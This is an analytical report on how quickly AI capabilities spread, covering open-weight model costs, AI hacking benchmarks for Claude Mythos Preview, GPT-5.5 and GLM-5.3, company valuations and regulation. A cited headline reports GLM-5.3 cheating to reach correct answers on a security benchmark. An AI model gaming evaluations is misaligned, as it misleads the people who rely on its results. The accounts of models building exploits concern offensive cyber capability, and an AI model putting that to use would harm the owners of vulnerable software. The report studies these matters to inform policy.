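A company starting from nothing would have to pay for much more than that, including researchers, data and enough chips to test ideas, most of which fail. DeepSeek reportedly owned $1 billion worth of chips. Even experienced companies need to experiment, since Mertens and colleagues found that one company can train two models whose compute efficiency differs more than fortyfold. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

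The smaller figure is still useful for estimating how a capability spreads, because DeepSeek published much of its method. A competent team that follows a published method can skip many of the failed experiments, so its costs may be closer to $6 million than to $1 billion. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year and methods threefold, the cost of a $5.6 million training run would also fall to about $320,000 after two years. Anyone who wants V3 itself doesn't need to train it, because DeepSeek gives the weights away.

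### Who can run the largest open-weight models

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026. Willison (2026) gives their size as 1.56 terabytes. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, most of them divided into 896 groups called experts. For each token, it uses only 16 experts plus some shared weights. This saves a lot of computation but very little memory, because the next token may need different experts and a fast system has to keep all of them loaded in memory.

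Mozilla's configuration for running Kimi K3 uses 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. Mozilla describes the model as open but says most people who have it can't run it.

A single user can run Kimi K3 on less hardware. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a set of instructions from a project that makes software for running models, calls for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and for several servers to handle production traffic. It also gives a setup with 16 older H200 chips in two servers. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report on Hugging Face, describes a successful installation on that hardware.

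Most individuals can't afford to buy 16 H200s, but they may be able to rent them. At the $2 an hour per chip that DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, 16 chips would cost $32 an hour, or $768 a day. H200s may well cost more, but a criminal group that expects a large ransom could probably afford several times that. The group would still have to find a company willing to rent it the chips.

A second-hand server with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory may be even cheaper. A user of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, estimated that one would cost between $6,230 and $9,150, though this figure is unverified. The model would run much more slowly than on accelerators. That would make it useless to a company with thousands of customers, but it might be good enough for someone who can leave an attack running for weeks.

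People with less hardware can run a smaller model, but it will be less capable. Tom's Hardware reports that, on the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 52.6, about 10 points below the top score. The best that fits on a single chip scored 40, about 23 points below. The usual estimate that open-weight models lag by a few months therefore understates the lag for someone who can't run the largest ones, although smaller models keep improving.

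Governments, large companies and well-funded criminals can meet the hardware requirements, which mainly exclude individuals with home computers, small research groups, and organisations such as clinics or volunteer software projects. Those excluded can still pay a hosting company to run Kimi K3, but they can't use it privately. A host can see what its customers ask and refuse to serve them, as the developer of a closed model can. A hacker may be able to find a host that doesn't check, but a clinic that can't legally send patient records to an outside company has to use a smaller model or buy the hardware.

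## Whether Claude Mythos had hacking ability that other models lacked

An average lag can't show whether a particular model has a dangerous ability that others lack. The best-documented claim that a model does concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Later tests suggest that other models could already recognise many of the software flaws it found. Mythos was well ahead at turning flaws into working attacks, but only for a few months.

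### What Anthropic claimed

A hacker has to find a flaw in a program and then build an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both tasks. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

The most striking evidence comes from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests by a team at Anthropic. The team had Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, try to turn flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The team also ran both models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the worst crash each could cause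 on a scale from one to five, where five meant complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and got no higher, while Mythos Preview reached level five on ten targets.

These experiments compared Mythos Preview only with Anthropic's earlier models. They are good evidence of a jump in hacking ability, but they don't show that competitors' models lacked the same ability.

Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, and wanted defenders to secure the most important systems first. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) predicted that models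 at this level would be widely available in 6 to 12 months. So Anthropic was claiming a temporary lead, which is the weak form of the scarcity premise.

### AISLE's test on isolated code

Stanislav Fort is the chief scientist of AISLE, a start-up whose system finds and fixes software flaws using whichever models suit the task. AISLE therefore benefits if customers believe they don't need Mythos. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes isolating the code relevant to flaws that Anthropic had publicised and showing it to small or cheap models, most of them open-weight.

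All eight models he tried found the flaw Anthropic had showcased in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. Another, DeepSeek's R1, came out more than a year before the flaw became public, so it can't have memorised the answer.

A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, was harder. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-120b identified the core of the problem and suggested nearly the same fix OpenBSD had adopted. Moonshot's Kimi K2 came close. The others did worse. One of Alibaba's Qwen models had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly but called the OpenBSD code "robust".

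A reader then gave one of the small models the corrected FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort repeated this check with seven models, testing most of them three times. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time, and 13 of the 19 answers were false alarms. The perfect score on the original code is therefore less impressive, since a model that reports a flaw in nearly any code would get the same score.

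False alarms add a lot of work in a large search. Suppose a scaffold sends a model 1,000 pieces of code, one of which has a serious flaw. If the model flags that piece and half of the sound ones, someone has to sort through about 500 reports to find the real flaw. The false alarm rate might be lower for ordinary code, because the corrected FreeBSD code differs only slightly from the faulty version and Fort's prompt encouraged the models to look for flaws.

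Fort acknowledges that he didn't test whether the models could search a whole codebase or build a working attack. They answered single questions without tools, often with hints about what to consider. When he asked how they would get round the main practical obstacle to exploiting the FreeBSD flaw, none found the solution Mythos Preview had used. Several suggested alternatives, which he did not test.

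### Whether a scaffold can do the searching

Recognising a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding it in an operating system, because whoever chose the extract already knew where to look. Carlini and colleagues ran their scaffold on OpenBSD a thousand times, for just under $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

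Fort replies that a scaffold can narrow the search, and that cheap models can make up for lower intelligence by examining far more code. Anthropic's method partly supports him. Carlini and colleagues had Claude rate each file from one to five on how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Copies of the model then examined different files, starting with the highest-rated, and a final copy checked their reports.

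But this scaffold narrowed the search to a whole file, without identifying the flaw, and relied on Claude for the ranking. Fort's experiment doesn't show that a small model could do the same. A scaffold can also remove many false alarms by running the program to see whether the supposed flaw causes a crash, but then the model must be able to trigger the flaw. Being good at building exploits therefore also helps a model find flaws reliably.

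AISLE has better evidence from real software. After the June export order cut off access to Mythos, Fort published *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, which compares how many vulnerabilities public records credit to AISLE and to Anthropic. For FreeBSD, each company received credit for three, and AISLE had started after the flaw Anthropic showcased was fixed. In the April release of OpenSSL, widely used encryption software, AISLE received credit for five vulnerabilities. Anthropic received credit for one of those five, which AISLE says it had reported 63 days earlier.

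This shows that a company could find serious, previously unknown flaws in heavily checked software without Mythos. It doesn't show that AISLE's system is as good at finding them, because the counts depend on how hard each company searched and how quickly maintainers published the results. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, so most could not yet appear in the public record. AISLE's results also come from a whole system, including a mixture of models and its staff's expertise. Fort doesn't claim to match Mythos at writing exploits.

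### How far ahead Mythos was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions for the two skills. It combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, mostly tests of building exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

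If models had followed the trend, they would have reached this level seven months later, around November 2026. Competitors didn't necessarily need that long to catch up, since any of them could also beat the trend.

Epoch AI found no benchmark still hard enough to compare how well the best models find flaws, so it looked at real software. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This is weaker evidence for Mythos than it looks, because Project Glasswing also brought a surge in spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

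The data-transfer tool curl was a useful test because its maintainers had already scanned it with other AI tools. A Mythos scan reported five vulnerabilities, but only one was real, and it was minor. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found more than earlier tools had. One heavily checked project can't settle the matter. Epoch AI concluded that the main improvement in finding flaws was probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious. Both save people a lot of work, even if the model finds few flaws that others would miss.

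### How soon other closed models caught up

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated 32-step network attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. On average, it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

For about three weeks, Mythos Preview was the only model known to have completed the attack. On April 30, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed it in two of ten attempts, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders were losing their head start faster than expected. GPT-5.5 also did slightly better on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, passing 71.4% to Mythos Preview's 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

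But AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had given its Glasswing partners a better one. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in three. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a different network attack, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts.

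The gap was wider on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks from known flaws. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview achieved the most serious kind of attack in 21 of 41 tasks. Only one other model on the public scoreboard did so in any task, succeeding in two with the help of a proprietary scaffold. Anthropic ran the tests of its own models, but the benchmark's creators checked the results. So in May, Mythos Preview had an ability that its competitors almost entirely lacked.

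By July 23 that had changed, at least for network attacks. UK AISI and CAISI wrote that four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, and that the most capable models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 20 on ExploitBench, close to Mythos Preview's 21. That average doesn't separate Anthropic's newer models from its competitors' models, so it is weaker evidence that another company had caught up at building exploits.

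OpenAI's later models can do considerably more. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models broke into a simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted attack route. They succeeded in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's typical cost at $168. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended.

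AISI has not yet reported tests of other companies' models on this network, so we can't tell from this result whether only OpenAI has this ability.

### When an open-weight model reached the same level

GLM-5.2, released in June, had caught up only with models older than Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in July, less than four months after Mythos Preview first did, but it built none of the most serious attacks on ExploitBench.

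Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, after holding back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic then ran its own tests, which Kumari (2026) describes in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is small enough to be chance. (Both rates look low beside the 21 of 41 reported in May because that figure counted a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded.)

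Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in a browser component and combine them into a working attack. Anthropic has a commercial and political interest in warning about Chinese open-weight models, but it was also admitting that anyone could download a model that nearly equalled its own restricted model on this test.

Other tests put GLM-5.3 lower. Epoch AI estimates a lag of six to seven months, which, counted back from August, puts the model's overall hacking ability level with that of closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). If it had the same number of attempts at each scenario, its overall success rate was at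 most about 23%. Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview's success rate on Irregular's benchmark as 29.2%, though the scenarios may not have been identical.

ExploitBench was also public by May, so Z.ai could have prepared GLM-5.3 for it. An open-weight model had probably matched Mythos Preview at building one kind of exploit after four to five months, but there is no good evidence that any had matched it at hacking in general.

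| Ability | First other closed model or system | First open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a flaw in isolated code | Before Mythos Preview | Before Mythos Preview |
| Finding unknown flaws in real software | AISLE's system, before Mythos Preview; relative skill unclear | GLM-5.3 with researchers' help, if not earlier |
| Completing The Last Ones at least once | GPT-5.5, after about 3 weeks | Kimi K3, after less than 4 months |
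| Completing The Last Ones in most attempts | By July 23, after 3.5 months | None reported |
| Building complete exploits on ExploitBench about as often | Possibly by July 23 | GLM-5.3, after 4 to 5 months |

Times in the table run from the April announcement. Anthropic and some of its partners had used the model for several weeks before that, so the real head start was a little longer.

Defenders mostly need to find and fix flaws, and they could already do much of this with other models. Attackers need exploits, and Mythos Preview's lead over other models was largest in developing them. Restricting it therefore kept a useful tool from attackers for a few months, and hampered defenders outside Project Glasswing less than the publicity suggested. In October, Anthropic replaced the project's arrangements with three levels of access for approved security professionals. By then, attackers could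 download GLM-5.3.

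## What replication would do to the value of AI companies

Mythos Preview's lead at building attacks lasted only a few months. A model with so short a lead can still recover its cost if customers spend enough before an equal model arrives. Investors in AI companies are betting that new models will keep recovering their costs in time, or that customers will have some other reason to stay.

### How a lead becomes profit

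A developer whose model has no equal can charge much more than the model costs to run. Once a competitor offers the same ability, each company can take customers from the other by cutting prices. Lower prices then shrink the margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers.

In June 2026, while the government was restricting new models, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, wrote that developers recover a significant part of a model's cost in the few months after they release it widely. After that, he wrote, the model is no longer at the frontier, "competition emerges, and margins compress" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

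An invented example shows how much a few weeks can matter. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and sells $1 billion a month for 12 months. The margin is 50% while the model leads and 15% afterwards. With a lead of *L* months, the developer earns, in billions of dollars:

0.5*L* + 0.15(12 − *L*) = 1.8 + 0.35*L*

The developer earns $3.9 billion with a six-month lead and $3.2 billion with a four-month lead, both more than the model cost. With a three-month lead, it earns $2.85 billion and loses money. It breaks even with a lead of about 3.4 months.

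The result also depends heavily on the margin after the lead ends:

| Later margin | Earned with a 3-month lead | Earned with a 6-month lead | Lead needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.5 billion | $3.0 billion | 6 months |
| 10% | $2.4 billion | $3.6 billion | 4.5 months |
| 15% | $2.85 billion | $3.9 billion | 3.4 months |
| 20% | $3.3 billion | $4.2 billion | 2 months |
| 25% | $3.75 billion | $4.5 billion | None |

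A developer can therefore survive fast copying if its customers will pay a little extra for a familiar product, but if it has to match the cheapest seller's price, it needs half a year as the only one with a model that good.

The example favors the developer because it assumes sales stay at $1 billion a month. If serving customers costs the same as before, reducing the margin from 50% to 15% means cutting the price by 41%, and customers would have to use 70% more to keep revenue steady. If usage didn't rise, the developer would need a lead of 4.7 months to break even.

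Ball's complaint was that government delays shorten the already brief period in which developers earn their money back. Suppose the developer with a four-month lead has to wait a month before releasing its model, while the competitor's release date and the end of sales stay the same. It loses a month of sales at the high margin, worth $500 million, so a profit of $200 million becomes a loss of $300 million. But a competitor that depends on distillation can't start until it can use the model, so the wait would delay its release too. Ball's argument is stronger when competitors do their own research.

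He also pointed out that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI services almost everywhere in the world. Nobody would spend $100 billion on a data centre to serve a hundred approved customers. A government that restricts a model to keep it scarce may therefore make it less profitable, even though scarcity usually raises profits.

### What investors are paying for

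Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Anthropic (2026) reported selling about 956 million new shares, which comes to $79 billion before fees.

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) reports that by October 31 its sales were running at about $81 billion a year. Investors were therefore paying more than 18 times annualized sales.

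Profits are much smaller. TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* gives an operating loss of $1.3 billion over the nine months. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, when revenue was $16.8 billion. (The much larger net loss that newspapers reported, over $80 billion in six months, was mostly an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable.)

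To earn 5% a year on $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would need $75 billion in annual operating profit. That would take about $680 billion in sales at an 11% margin, or $300 billion at 25%. The share price makes most sense if margins widen as the company grows, and copying of its models would make that harder.

Anthropic's gross margin, which leaves out research costs, was 85% in the first half of 2026, up from 12% a year earlier, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic's Gross Margin Rocketed to 85% From 12% in a Year* (2026). At that margin, it could halve its prices and still keep 70% of each sale as gross profit, so it has far more room to cut prices than the developer in the example.

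But leaving out research costs makes the business look more profitable than it is. OnlyCFO, in *Anthropic's S-1*, quotes a disclosure that models released in the six months to September 30 brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. Anthropic therefore has to keep paying for new models to keep its revenue, whereas an ordinary software company can sell the same program for years. OnlyCFO calculates that counting half of research and development as a cost of sales would cut the gross margin to 55.5%. On the same figures, counting all of it would cut the margin to about 26%.

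The 80% figure fits Ball's account, but it doesn't show that competitors cause older models to lose their value. Anthropic's own new models replace its old ones, and many customers would move to a better Claude even if Anthropic had no competitors.

Less is known about OpenAI, which has filed to go public but is still private. A funding round in March 2026 valued it at $852 billion (Your AI Reference, 2026). *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a report from the same month that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion. Investors were paying up to 34 times sales, an even bigger bet on future growth. Both figures predate the release of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

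### Copying as a risk in Anthropic's prospectus

A company selling shares to the public has to disclose what could go wrong. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, contains 88 risk factors by Mint's count. One is that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow", a line quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Anthropic adds that substantially all its revenue comes from its AI tools. It has no other business to fall back on, whereas Google could lose its lead in AI and still live on advertising.

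Lawyers put almost every imaginable danger into a prospectus, so listing one doesn't mean the company expects it to happen. Anthropic's figures are more informative. It estimates that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its rules. Mint thinks these customers probably include other AI companies that train on Claude's answers, and OnlyCFO thinks they are mainly such companies.

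OnlyCFO's reading is hard to reconcile with the campaigns Anthropic has described. The largest, which Anthropic linked to Alibaba, would have produced about 288 billion tokens even on generous assumptions. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, that would have cost the operators about $7 million. It would take hundreds of campaigns that size to reach $1.7 billion. Unless Anthropic has missed most of the distillation, much of the money more likely comes from people in China and elsewhere who buy access through resellers for ordinary work.

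Anthropic earns money from the accounts it wants to close, and it warns that stricter enforcement could slow its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Guarding the weights also costs money. Anthropic delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). If most of a model's profit comes in its first few months, a month's delay is a large loss. The delay might still be worthwhile, since a thief could sell the same model at once, while a competitor that trains its own needs months to catch up.

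Falling margins would hurt Anthropic more than most companies because it can't easily cut its costs. Mint puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion. TechCentral.ie counts at least $417 billion for chips and servers that Anthropic must pay for regardless of how its business does. Customers can leave much faster than Anthropic can get out of these commitments. Zvi reports that the company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the share sale. That would cover several bad years but not a permanent fall in margins.

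### Whether models are becoming interchangeable

Commoditisation happens when buyers stop caring which seller's product they get, as with corn or crude oil. Kannegieter (2025), in *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously*, argued that this could happen to AI models if open models catch up with closed ones or if closed models keep matching each other. No company would then have a lasting advantage in performance, and each would have to follow the others' price cuts.

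Prices have fallen. According to Morningstar figures in TechCentral.ie, processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance cost $17 at the end of 2024 and 50 cents in autumn 2026, a drop of 97%. OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. The 97% drop doesn't prove that competition is reducing profits, because running a model of a given ability also got much cheaper. Anthropic's gross margin rose while prices were falling.

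Customers are also using open models much more. On Vercel's service, which lets software developers send requests to many different models, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that passed through OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic most of its growth. By contrast, they say hardly anyone used R1 for valuable work when it came out.

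Spending has moved much less than usage. Anthropic alone still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent through Vercel in August. That left at most about a third for open models, which accounted for more than half of the text. Customers therefore paid nearly twice as much per token for Anthropic's models as for open ones, and possibly more. On OpenRouter, a similar service, closed providers took 96% of model revenue between May and September 2025. These figures don't show whether open models' share of revenue has grown, because the two services have different customers and some of the rest of Vercel's spending went to other closed companies.

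Part of the explanation may be that customers care about the cost of a finished job. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) takes this point from the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who argues that whether a model is a commodity depends on the task. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5. If Opus can finish a job with less than half as many tokens, it is the cheaper model for that job, and it may also save an engineer an afternoon of checking. Either model can summarise an email well enough, so the customer may as well use Kimi for that.

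Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks that even a 90% price cut wouldn't shrink total spending on AI as long as usage keeps growing at its current pace. He may be right about revenue, but profit could still fall. At a gross margin of 85%, Anthropic spends 15 cents to earn a dollar. After a 90% price cut, the same work would bring in 10 cents. Unless the cost of running the models also fell, the company would lose money on every request, and a tenfold increase in usage would multiply the loss by ten.

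### Reasons for customers to stay

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for investors, accepts that benchmark leads fade, with a half-life of 6 to 12 months, but argues that switching to another model remains difficult. It says Anthropic's real protection is Claude Code, its programming tool, which large companies have built into the systems they use to test and release software. A company that replaced the underlying model would have to check those systems again, and a downloaded open model wouldn't come with the support that big customers expect.

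There is some evidence for this. OnlyCFO reports that Anthropic's business customers were spending on average nine times as much as a year earlier, though a few very large accounts could distort that average. Customers may also be spending more because the market is booming rather than because they are loyal. A better test is whether they stay when another company has a better model, a situation Anthropic faced in the third quarter.

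Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Zvi attributes the slowdown partly to weaker Claude models and an impressive new one from OpenAI, and expected growth to pick up with Opus 5.5. Annualized sales then rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October. This suggests that customers respond quickly to which model is best, and that the product around the model protects Anthropic less than PitchBook thinks. But revenue still grew by almost half in the bad quarter, which wouldn't happen to a corn seller who charged too much. The competitor that mattered most was OpenAI, another closed developer, so Anthropic could lose much of its advantage even if every open model disappeared.

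Anthropic also depends on cloud companies to reach customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sold 48% of its services by revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. They bill the customer and keep a fee, and Anthropic warns that they could favour their own models. If models became interchangeable, the cloud companies would be in a strong position to demand a larger fee, because they already have the customer's account.

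Computing capacity is a more solid advantage. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, and a company with an equally good model can't take Anthropic's customers without the chips to serve them. But specialist hosts such as Fireworks can supply that capacity for any open model. The contracts that guarantee Anthropic's supply of chips also oblige it to pay for them even when demand falls.

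Anthropic's main plan is to keep having the newest model. As Zvi reads the prospectus, the company expects to do this by using AI to improve AI, and warns that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. If that works, research on each new model might cost less and the next lead might last longer. Cloutier and colleagues, who think open and closed models move in cycles, are also less pessimistic about the leading companies than their findings on catching up might suggest.

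### Goldstein and Salib on natural monopoly

Some legal scholars worry that one or two AI companies will have too much power over prices, while investors worry that AI companies will have too little. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two, such as a railway line between two towns. Training a model is expensive but each answer is cheap to produce, so the company with the most customers can spread that expense over the most customers. It also collects the most user data, which could improve its models and attract more users.

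Goldstein and Salib think cheap imitation undermines this account. They rely on an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability halves every eight months. If the cost of laying track had fallen that fast, a competitor could have built a second railway two years after the first for an eighth of the price, and the first railway's owner could not have charged high fares for long.

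Their other reason is that adding compute brings diminishing returns, so a follower with much less compute can offer a model nearly as good at a much lower price. They conclude that a company can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that its newest model can do and no open-weight model can. OpenAI originally charged $10 per million input tokens for o3, and $1.25 for its more capable successor, GPT-5.

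They also compare training costs with the size of the market. A model that costs $1 billion to train and about $5 billion to run might bring in more than $10 billion, which leaves room for several developers. They add that user data matters less than it did, because developers now improve models mainly by building virtual environments to train them in. In 2017 Google had the money, the computers and the transformer design, yet OpenAI and Anthropic later overtook it.

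The evidence on lags and costs supports most of this, at least for abilities that are a year old. But their figure for the cost of competing at the frontier is much too low, because it covers one training run and leaves out the research behind it. OnlyCFO's calculation implies that Anthropic spent about 59% of its revenue, or roughly $9.6 billion, on research and development in the first half of 2026. Few companies can afford that. So there could still be only three or four sellers at the frontier, while dozens compete to sell abilities that are a year old.

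Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which AI companies have enormous revenues but very thin margins. Customers would get most of the benefit, and today's valuations would look far too high. Anthropic's gross margin has risen so far, but it has been high for only about a year, and a company can have a wide margin on its newest model shortly before someone else matches that model.

### Whether open models discourage investment

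If competitors can copy a model before it has paid for itself, companies may stop building new ones. In July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" for this reason. He also feared, as Stout quotes him, that a world dominated by open weights would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure because no company could profit from it.

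Stout thinks Ball's argument is inconsistent. Customers will pay for the newest models if those models can do valuable things that free ones can't. If customers prefer the free ones, the newest models weren't worth the extra price. Private companies also fund plenty of free software. Linux does much of what Windows does, yet it didn't end investment in software, and Android and much of cloud computing are built on it.

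This reply overlooks that a product can benefit its users greatly and still not repay its developer. If any factory could sell copies of a new medicine after three months, few companies would pay for the trials, even if the medicine were worth a great deal to patients. Similarly, customers in the invented example may get far more than $3 billion worth of benefit from the model over its life, yet a developer that expects a three-month lead and a 15% margin afterwards would be foolish to build it. Goldstein and Salib's own argument supports Ball here. Drawing on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, they argue that some market power can be good because the prospect of temporary profits leads companies to fund innovation, as it does with patents.

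Linux is also an imperfect comparison. Companies that sell servers or phones contribute to Linux because a better operating system helps them sell their products. Nvidia and Amazon, which already publish open-weight models (Nemotron and Ergo), might keep funding them for the same reason. It is less clear that they would spend tens of billions of dollars a year to build more capable frontier models if nobody could charge for them.

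So Ball's mechanism is sound, but the evidence doesn't yet support him. Open models have trailed frontier models by months since at least 2023, while investors have put record amounts into frontier developers. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by June 2026 and raised another $79 billion in November. Investment might have been even higher without open models, but it seems unlikely that a lack of money was holding these companies back. Ball's employer would also gain from less competition. The danger would be greater if open models trailed by only a few weeks, or if investors lost patience before the large profits arrived.

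Ball also attributes China's open releases partly to a familiar strategy of aggressive exports, which suggests that Chinese companies are selling below cost to ruin their competitors. Stout answers that a company doing this normally expects to raise its prices once its competitors are gone. A developer that has released a model's weights can't do that with the same model, because anyone can keep running it for free, although the developer could stop releasing the weights of later models.

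### How share prices have reacted

Technology shares fell sharply in January 2025 on news that DeepSeek had trained strong models cheaply. Kannegieter explains that investors feared demand for Nvidia's chips would disappear if good models needed little hardware. Shares in Nvidia and other chip companies soon recovered. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that cheaper AI would lead people to use much more of it, which could raise total demand for hardware.

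That episode tested opinions about chips but not about OpenAI or Anthropic, which were private and had no share price to fall. Kannegieter pointed out that Nadella's argument was good news for Microsoft's cloud business but not necessarily for OpenAI, because people can use far more AI without using any particular company's models.

AI shares fell heavily again in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% on November 5, the day after Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the building of data centres. Hindustan Times linked an earlier fall in October to concern that AI spending was outpacing demand, made worse by reports that Anthropic's growth had slowed. Cheap copies of frontier models are one possible reason to doubt the returns on AI spending,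 but nobody has separated their effect on share prices from that of the other worries.

Two weeks after the November fall, Anthropic priced its shares above its original range of $70 to $78. NDTV Profit cites reports that investors had asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were on sale. They bought despite having read the warning about narrowing differences between models. But expectations had already fallen since mid-August, when shareholders were talking about a valuation of $2 trillion. TechCentral.ie attributes the drop to the slower growth in the third quarter.

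If competition pushed margins down permanently, the losses might spread well beyond the developers. Kannegieter expected value to move from models to the applications built on them and to the chips and data centres that run them. But Google and Amazon could lose too, because they own shares in Anthropic, supply its computing and resell its models. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on computing from each. The International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI proves less profitable than expected, in which share prices fall, debts become harder to repay and the promised revenue never arrives.

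## How regulation could change if capabilities spread quickly

If other developers will match a dangerous capability within months, a government might decide that restricting the first model is pointless and work on defences instead. It might just as reasonably act earlier, before anyone builds or publishes the capability, because nobody can recall it afterwards. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that AI companies were lobbying Washington over this choice in the summer of 2026, with some claiming that safety comes from spreading powerful AI and others from containing it.

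A government could also compromise by regulating companies or services instead of models, or by continuing to restrict models but lifting each restriction once an equally capable model is public.

### The July letter and Anthropic's refusal

After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, American officials were reportedly considering barring US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and organisations responded on July 24 with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that the letter had 235 signatories by August 2. Microsoft's later copy of the letter (2026) lists OpenAI, Google and Amazon among them. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026).

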